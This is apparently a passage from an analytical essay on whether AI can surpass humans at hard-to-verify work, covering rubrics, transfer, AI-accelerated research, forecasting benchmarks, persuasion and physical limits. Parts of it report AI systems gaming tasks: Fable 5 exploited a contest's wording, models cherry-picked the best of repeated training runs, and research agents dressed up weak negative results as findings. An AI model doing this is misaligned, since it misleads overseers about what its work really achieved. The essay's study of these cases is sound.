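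The restricted view is harder to refute than the claim of a general barrier at human level, because it accounts for the successes in chess and mathematics. Its supporters point out that people and machines get very good at most things only through practice with feedback. For much work, developers can't buy that feedback because nobody has recorded it, and they can't easily simulate it either. A simulated market, for example, would need to include what real customers want, which is what a company is trying to find out. In *AI Takeoff*, forum user ronbodkin (2026) quotes Tom Reed's argument that in most fields outside programming, the data for superintelligence will become available only once companies use AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, the lack of data delays progress but doesn't permanently limit it.

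In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) calls the restricted view the most common argument he hears against imminent superintelligence. He replies that AI can be worse at hard-to-check tasks and still improve at them, that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, and that models carry skills over from checkable tasks to others. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check work, and that four more years of current trends would probably make it superhuman at many such tasks.

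### Being behind and not improving

Judging philosophical arguments should be among the hardest work to check. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, built a benchmark called LMCA from more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models score the same arguments, and the benchmark compares their scores. Todd reports that models have improved rapidly over three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

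LMCA can show that models are catching up with experts, but it is poorly suited to showing that models have passed them, because a model that noticed a flaw every expert had missed would lose marks for disagreeing. The benchmark also tests how well a model judges arguments, which may be easier than thinking of good ones.

Another of Todd's examples is TastEval, which tries to measure "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments. A model designs experiments to find, for example, the best way to adapt another model to a task. Better designs reach the same performance with less computing power, so the test can score them. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. But the test sets the goal in advance, whereas a researcher also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

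Todd cites Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal assignments for AI agents. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. He takes the two figures from separate leaderboard pages, and the earlier page's URL labels it version 1, so changes to the test may explain some of the gain. A system that completes 16% of these assignments is still a long way from replacing a good lawyer.

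Todd also cites book sales and reader preferences. About 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and they brought in about 10% of revenue, so on average they each earned less than half as much as other books. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to the work of celebrated novelists more than half the time. But a quiz can test only passages, not whether a novel's plot holds together for hundreds of pages.

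METR found a similar mixture of weakness and improvement when it added more open-ended tasks to its measurements in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

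Pass marks can hide this kind of improvement. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment in which 12 models, released over three years, were given the same piece of research to reproduce. Finer measurements showed that an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had been improving steadily for years. The first models' attempts were so poor that a checker would have had nothing to grade, which would have made the task itself look impossible to check.

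Epoch AI's staff have also tried to automate their own jobs. In February 2026, AI failed every task that Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave it. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% on a larger collection of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement because the tasks changed and the later test gave partial credit.

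Todd's claim that AI is improving at hard-to-check work is therefore well supported. His forecast that it will become superhuman is less certain, because most of these tests compare models with experts or ask people for their opinion, so they can't show whether the improvement will continue once models are better than the people judging them.

### What can replace a verifier

One way to train a model when no program can check its work is to use a scoring rubric, which divides a vague judgement into narrower ones. For a contract review, an expert might award 3 points for noticing a missing liability clause, 3 for inventing no facts, 2 for citing the right law and 2 for clear advice. A language model then scores the review on each criterion, and the total is the reward used in training.

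A model trained with a rubric can outperform the expert who wrote it, because people who know what to look for still miss things. But the training doesn't reward the model for noticing a problem that isn't in the rubric, even if the most valuable advice is something the expert never considered.

A learned judge, like the one in reinforcement learning from human feedback, can score many more attempts than people could read. It can average out the quirks of individual raters, but it also learns any mistake that most of them make. If raters mistake confidence for accuracy, the judge will give confident answers higher scores, and the model trained on those scores will learn to sound confident. The grader ceiling therefore still applies, and reward hacking can push real performance below it.

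AI can help people judge harder work than they could judge alone. Yang and colleagues note that when a task approaches the limits of evaluators' expertise, they may need a model's help to find errors. Someone who would not have found the flaw in a long argument may recognise it when a model points it out. This doesn't help with flaws that the person can't recognise even when they are pointed out.

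Developers can also reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer repeatedly, neither of which requires human ratings. Yang and colleagues warn that such rewards are more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation because they rely less on independent evidence.

Some work can be split into parts that are easier to check. For a market report, a program can check the arithmetic, and a judge can check whether each cited document supports its claim. The model might become better than any analyst at getting the arithmetic right and supporting its claims. But the report could pass every check and still answer the wrong question, and someone would have to judge the report as a whole to recognise that.

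Learning from real outcomes can avoid the judge's limits entirely. A system that sets prices for a shop can learn from the profits, even if every expert thinks its prices are foolish. But outcomes take time and depend partly on luck. Suppose one strategy succeeds 50% of the time and a better one 55%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance requires about 1,600 trials of each, or 3,200 in total. A popular website can run that many trials in an afternoon, but a company choosing between merger strategies can't.

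Some work is also hard to check because testing it directly would be too dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* discusses research on making a superintelligent system safe. The direct test would be to build the system and see what happened, but human evaluators judging the research without that test could reward work that merely looks good to them.

These methods support Todd's claim that checkability is a matter of degree, but only up to a point, because tasks can be hard to check for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter on it expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. This is reasonable because developers can get more feedback on those tasks by spending more money,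 whereas more training with a consistently wrong judge makes the model better at getting the judge's approval.

### Whether skills transfer from mathematics and code

Models may not need feedback on every task. A model that learns to check its steps and abandon failed approaches in mathematics might do the same when it plans a project. But it can't learn facts about a particular client or industry from mathematics.

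Experiments on transfer have had mixed results. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other areas. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other areas, while versions trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

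Whether gains carry over depends on the subject as well as the training method. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* that models improved at mathematics, code and science after reinforcement learning in other domains. In logic, simulation and work with tables, the models made meaningful gains only when trained in the same domain. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from, so reinforcement learning may have had more to build on in those subjects. Wen and colleagues' mathematics-trained model did not improve on a test with many physics problems.

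These experiments mostly measured transfer from one checkable task to another, because the researchers needed answers they could mark, so the results provide little direct evidence about writing, strategy or judgement. The improvement on LMCA and similar tests is consistent with transfer, but it may also have come from larger models, human ratings or rubrics. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes in a commercial model.

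Other results suggest that progress carries over only partly to work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Because METR's tasks were both easier and more checkable, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from checkability.

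Benchmarks may also make transfer look better than it is. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses an OpenAI test on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts, even though AI's effect on the economy remained small. Much real work is messy, but the article suggests that researchers mostly measure clean, well-defined tasks because they need tests that run quickly and automatically.

### AI research as a feedback loop

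AI research includes some work that is easy to check and some that is hard to check. A computer can measure how well a language model predicts new text or how long it takes to train, but no program can decide which question is worth studying or whether a better benchmark score will be useful to anyone.

Progress in AI research could also affect every other field. If AI can do the research, each system can help build a better successor, which is called recursive self-improvement. Todd thinks AI might discover, perhaps within a year, methods of learning that need much less feedback, and that finding them is probably a checkable task. These methods could then speed up progress at work that is hard to check, though they would help less where the relevant data does not exist.

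AI is already good at the most checkable parts of the research. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result but exploited the wording of the task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who worked with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

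Inventing a new method is harder, even when a computer can score the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to run experiments and no internet access.

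On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods over similar training times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best scores, which makes even a useless method look good. If the random variation in scores follows a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

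Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the idea even when they knew it.

The restricted view doesn't explain this failure well, because the test had a measurable goal. The failure is better evidence against Todd's suggestion that AI could soon discover much better learning methods by itself. But the test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have scored much worse.

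Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the part of research that no program can score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

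The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed research directions much like the human authors' but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

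The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same weaknesses as Opus 4.8 on one of the questions.

Kirgis and colleagues also explain why it would be hard to train a model on reviewers' verdicts. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such verdicts would need many of them to learn what good research is, and it would still inherit any preferences the reviewers shared.

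### How much AI has sped up AI research

If AI can do much of the engineering but little of the open-ended work, it might still speed up research a great deal. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most detailed outside study so far, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

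METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

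This is evidence that a feedback loop has begun, but it doesn't show that the loop extends to work that is hard to check. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

Work that AI can't speed up could limit how much faster research gets. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so researchers finish about 1.8 times as many projects. Even instant coding would only double their output. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of argument to estimate Anthropic's acceleration, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The limit rises if AI also helps researchers decide what to try.

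Arvind Narayanan, one of Kirgis's co-authors, expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people continue to do the work between those tasks. He also warns that productivity gains are obvious at once, while real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. A laboratory could therefore run more and more experiments without learning much more from them.

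### Whether the loop could run away

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that self-improvement will lead to a sudden explosion in AI ability. He argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In his view, useful ideas get harder to find, and maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources.

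A simplified version of the loop shows what "sustain itself" means. Suppose every improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement g times as large. If g is less than 1, a single improvement eventually leads to a total of

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g).

If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A loop that needed to be five to ten times stronger to reach that point would have a g between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only about 11% to 25% to each improvement.

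METR's November estimate weakens Naam's September claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But a doubled pace doesn't refute Naam's main claim, because a loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress, and METR's figures do not establish that g has reached 1.

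Even if Naam is right, AI need not stop at human level. He expects it to progress extremely quickly compared with nearly any other technology. A weak feedback loop adds little to each improvement, but researchers can keep making new improvements and buying more computing power.

ronbodkin's forecast gives a rough idea of how much hard-to-check judgement could matter. It separates two skills in AI research. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold up in large models, which researchers can check by training the large model. The other is recognising whether a better score means that a model is really more useful, which is much harder to check.

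If both skills improve at the faster rate assumed for the checkable one, the forecast date for AI that dominates top experts is June 2027. If the hard-to-check skill improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month delay depends heavily on the assumed rates. The model also assumes that the hard-to-check skill will keep improving, which supporters of the restricted view would dispute.

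## Tasks that may leave little room above humans

A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. When that gap is small, better training can't take a machine far beyond people.

### Games with and without headroom

In tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), no player can do better than draw against a careful opponent. A computer can confirm this by listing all 255,168 possible games. A cleverer player might still win more often against careless opponents by setting traps.

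Checkers leaves a little more room above the best humans. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that the game is also a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, widely considered the best human player, lost only a handful of games in about four decades. In 1994 he drew all six games he played against Schaeffer's program Chinook before illness forced him to withdraw. A perfect player would probably have drawn most games against him.

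Predicting a fair coin toss also leaves no room above humans, but for a different reason. A guess made before the toss will be right half the time on average, and greater intelligence doesn't improve those odds.

Chess must also have a ceiling, but it is far above the best humans, since top engines are rated about 700 Elo points higher than they are. The top engines mostly draw with each other. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, and a top engine loses one game in 50 to a perfect player and draws the rest, the perfect player would score 51%, a lead of only 7 Elo points. Engines might therefore have almost no room left to improve, even though humans have a great deal. The draws between engines don't prove this, since both engines may overlook the same moves.

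### Error that nobody can remove

In forecasting, the limit comes from chance and missing information. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who gives it a probability of q should expect a score of

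0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q².

The best forecast is 70%, which has an expected score of 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22. More generally, if the true chance is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster's skill. In this example, being ten percentage points off adds 0.01 to a score of 0.21. Researchers would need about 660 independent questions of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

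Irreducible error can fall when a forecaster learns more. Suppose a new poll is equally likely to show that a candidate has a 90% or a 50% chance of winning an election. Before the poll, the best forecast is 70% and the expected score is 0.21. For someone who sees the poll, the expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. A machine that can interpret evidence no better than people might still beat them by finding more of it.

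### The claim that people are already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations let AI far outperform people. They think that in many other areas irreducible error is high and people are close to that limit. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, quotes two predictions they based on this view: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the forecasters work in teams with simple tools.

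In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on joint work, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability. In chess the limit is computation, in writing it is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is knowledge. Computers can clearly overcome the limit on computation. The limit on knowledge affects machines too, since no amount of thought can replace every drug trial, but it need not keep them at human level if they can choose better experiments or learn more from the results.

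AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the idea that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a broader doubt in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, that none of them is likely to be infinite, and that the maximum might be close to human level. This is a reasonable possibility for any one task, but by 2017 programs had already passed people by a wide margin at chess and Go, which was evidence against the general claim.

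François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, gives a reason why human intelligence might be close to the maximum. In posts from March 2026, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because more work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that individual people are not quite at the optimum and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

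No learner can extract more information than its data contains, so some bound on efficiency is plausible, but Chollet provides no measurement of how close people are to it. Results on his ARC-AGI-3 puzzles suggest some room above humans, since GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the median person who completed it. The best human players may be much closer to the optimum than the median.

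Performance also depends on how much experience a system learns from. AlphaGo Zero probably learned less from each game than a professional would, but it played millions of games. A machine can therefore learn less efficiently than a person and still become far better at the task.

Smith had suggested something like Chollet's view a year earlier. He thought people might be specialised in finding patterns in sparse data and communicating them, and might already be near the theoretical maximum at this. That would explain why Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but only fairly smart when discussing where to have lunch. AI could surpass Tao at mathematics without ever becoming much better than a thoughtful person at choosing restaurants.

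As a counter-argument, Smith suggests that some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", might be too complex for a person to grasp or explain but orderly enough for a machine to use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone being able to state the rules they follow. Smith suggests that economics or turbulent air might contain similar regularities. If so, people would be near the limit only for patterns they can grasp, and the room for improvement would be in patterns they have never been able to use. However, language is his only established example, and people had already mastered it in practice.

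Even a small amount of headroom may matter. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages can compound or decide a contest, so a system doesn't need an enormous advantage at each step. Suppose a gambler stakes 2% of their current money on each of 10,000 even bets. If they win 50% of the bets, they will typically lose about 86% of their money. If they win 52%, they will typically end with about 400 times what they started with.

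Alexander reports a startup founder's claim that an AI forecaster turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He thinks speed explains much of this, because an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. But the founder did not expect to repeat it, since the AI had already made most of the easy profits. Such gains stop compounding when opportunities run out or competitors adapt.

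### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

Forecasting is a good test of these claims because Narayanan and Kapoor named it in advance and forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The human standard comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who first found that political experts predicted little better than chance, then identified a small group of much better forecasters, whom he called superforecasters.

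The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its accuracy index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. In the autumn of 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

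In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a tie. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time (one-sided p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

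Half of the benchmark's questions concern data series such as stock prices, where computers have a clear advantage because they can look up past figures. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more often require judgement about unusual events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that the overlapping margins of error are more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead. It also cautioned that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

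*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, emphasized that last point much more. It objected that the benchmark compares constantly improving machines with people who worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. In its view, the strongest experiments show that teams of forecasters outperform individuals. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was particularly about teams.

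Good Judgment also raised the possibility that models copy market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A price already combines many people's judgements, so a model could score well by repeating it.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how forecasters would score on ForecastBench's market questions if they submitted the market price unchanged. ForecastBench's test models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price after a correction for the number of tests, and none did significantly better.

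Copying doesn't fully explain the tie at the top. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. They scored 4.7 points more than someone copying the prices would, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 more. The evidence of adding something to the price was strongest for these two, but it did not hold up after the correction.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a comparison that avoids both problems. Each season, its professionals answer the same new questions as the bots, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, the two groups shared 99 questions. For most of them, Metaculus took the median forecast of ten professionals and the median forecast of the ten best bots. For numerical questions, it averaged each group's forecasts instead. Wilson (2026) gives the scores for all six comparisons in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

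| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These scores are logarithmic. For yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, while −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

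The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The bot team's score fell to −12.08 when it included all 274 bots. Averaging works poorly when most of the added forecasters are much weaker than the first few.

AI's ranking in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, also depends on which humans it is compared with. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on an ordinary Claude model came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Specialised systems did better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that one came third in that tournament and another was leading the summer tournament on 20 August.

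By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI equalled or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions. The Metaculus comparison supports "equalled". None of this falsifies Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI may match trained people but will not meaningfully outperform them.

### Why a tie doesn't locate the limit

When an AI system first matches people, its score alone may not show whether it will stop there or keep improving. Alexander therefore proposed watching what happens next. If AI forecasters level off near the best humans, that would suggest people are close to a real limit, perhaps in other fields too, while continued improvement would suggest the opposite. In July he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The bots' gain between spring and summer was too small to distinguish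 from chance (p = 0.784), so it doesn't yet favor either outcome.

Nobody can tell from the scores how much room is left without knowing the true chances of the events. Harford observes that 68.9 is a lot worse than omniscience, but even the best possible forecaster wouldn't be omniscient. If the true chance of every event were either 89% or 11%, a flawless forecaster would score about 69, so the superforecasters would already be at the limit. They would be far from the limit if better research could settle most of the questions in advance.

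Disagreement gives better evidence. If two people forecast a and b, the Brier score of their average forecast is the average of their scores minus

(a − b)² / 4.

If one forecaster says 80%, another says 60%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. A forecast of 70% would have a squared error of 0.09. Two equally accurate forecasters who disagree therefore can't both be at the limit of accuracy, because the average of their forecasts would be more accurate than either.

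The professionals and the bots did disagree. In the spring the professionals scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Logarithmic scores also reward averaging forecasts, so a mixed team would probably have beaten either side, and the professionals must have had some room to improve. That room may have been small, because if the two sides typically disagreed by ten percentage points, averaging their forecasts would improve the Brier score by only 0.0025.

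Other evidence suggests that better forecasters could avoid some errors. The forecaster de Neufville, who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that bots can't read some web pages and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. He concludes that they aren't close to the best performance they could reach. The bots also gather evidence that people would rarely have time to find, such as Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

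Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and machine, have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Repeated underestimates are stronger evidence of a flaw, because forecasters could notice the pattern and adjust. Some experts, though, deny that there is a problem to explain.

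AI may also still be worse than people at some kinds of forecasting. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was much worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to assess, because nobody knows the most persuasive thing that anyone could say. *Superhuman isn't well specified* points out that results depend on how far a person's view has to move and how strongly they hold it. It discusses an experiment in which language models were more persuasive than most human users of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers hadn't told users that they were talking to AI, and abandoned publication after this caused an outcry.

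*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) bears more directly on the prediction. People took an online quiz for money while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into particular answers, some right and some wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for success. Claude was more successful overall, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered the quiz-takers' earnings.

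Claude therefore beat paid human persuaders at getting people to act against their financial interests. But those persuaders weren't trained negotiators or fraudsters, and the quiz-takers didn't know the advice would cost them money. Persuading someone to accept a wrong answer to a factual question is also much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings. The result weakens but does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction.

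*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is a study of what makes AI more persuasive, with almost 77,000 participants and 19 language models. Further training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, so ordinary models had clearly not reached the limit. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so part of the improvement may have come from saying untrue things. The study doesn't show how the best-trained models would compare with the most persuasive people.

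### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Scientists have studied the limits of weather prediction more closely than those of politics or persuasion. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* quotes the conclusion of Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who described the "butterfly effect", that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent". Since the 1960s, meteorologists have usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

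In a simple chaotic system, small errors double at a steady rate. If they double every two days, measurements that are ten times as accurate extend the forecast by 6.6 days, and there is no final limit to what better instruments could achieve. Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be less forgiving, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. Suppose that observing features half as large adds four days to a forecast, halving the size again adds two, and the next halving adds one. However fine the measurements become, the total gain can't exceed

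4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 days.

In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) re-examined the two-week limit using GraphCast, a DeepMind model trained on decades of weather records. For forecasts in 2020, they worked backwards from the weather that occurred to find small corrections to the starting conditions. These corrections reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

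Real forecasters can't make such corrections, because they don't know the later weather. Some of the corrections also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21% at most. Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so AI models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit could still be right, but it looks less secure than it did.

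Forecasts for well under two weeks ahead also had room to improve. In 2024, Price and colleagues reported that GenCast, another DeepMind model, was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures they tested, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. A large team of experts with a supercomputer produced the European system, so it is a much higher human standard than any individual forecaster. GenCast learned from past weather without anyone giving it the equations of physics, so it may have learned the kind of complex regularities that Smith had in mind.

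## Whether the efficiency of the brain sets a limit for machines

The limits on weather forecasts come from the atmosphere, so they apply to every forecaster. Some people think there is also a limit on thinking machines themselves, and that the brain is already close to it. They point out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, that evolution has improved nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, and that a child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs.

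These are all facts about efficiency, meaning how much a system achieves with a given amount of energy, time or data. A limit on efficiency limits performance only if the system can't get more of those resources.

### The least energy a computation needs

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information has a minimum energy cost. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has only one possible value. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for this loss of disorder by absorbing heat of at least

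E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that spent all of its 20 watts on erasing bits at this price could erase about 7 × 10²¹ of them a second.

The brain appears to do far less than that. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, estimates that its synapses, the connections between neurons, perform roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. That leaves enough energy for 7 million to 70 million erasures per operation. If an operation needed only one erasure, the brain would be millions of times less efficient than physics allows. Yudkowsky has put the gap at about a factor of a million. Cannell thinks the gap is a factor of ten or less, because he thinks a synaptic operation must use much more energy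 than one erasure.

One reason is reliability. Random heat can flip a bit unless an energy barrier holds it in place. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts (eV), close to Landauer's minimum, fails almost half the time, and a barrier of 0.1 eV fails about 1% of the time. A computer chip needs almost perfect reliability, which takes about 1 eV, or 50 times the minimum.

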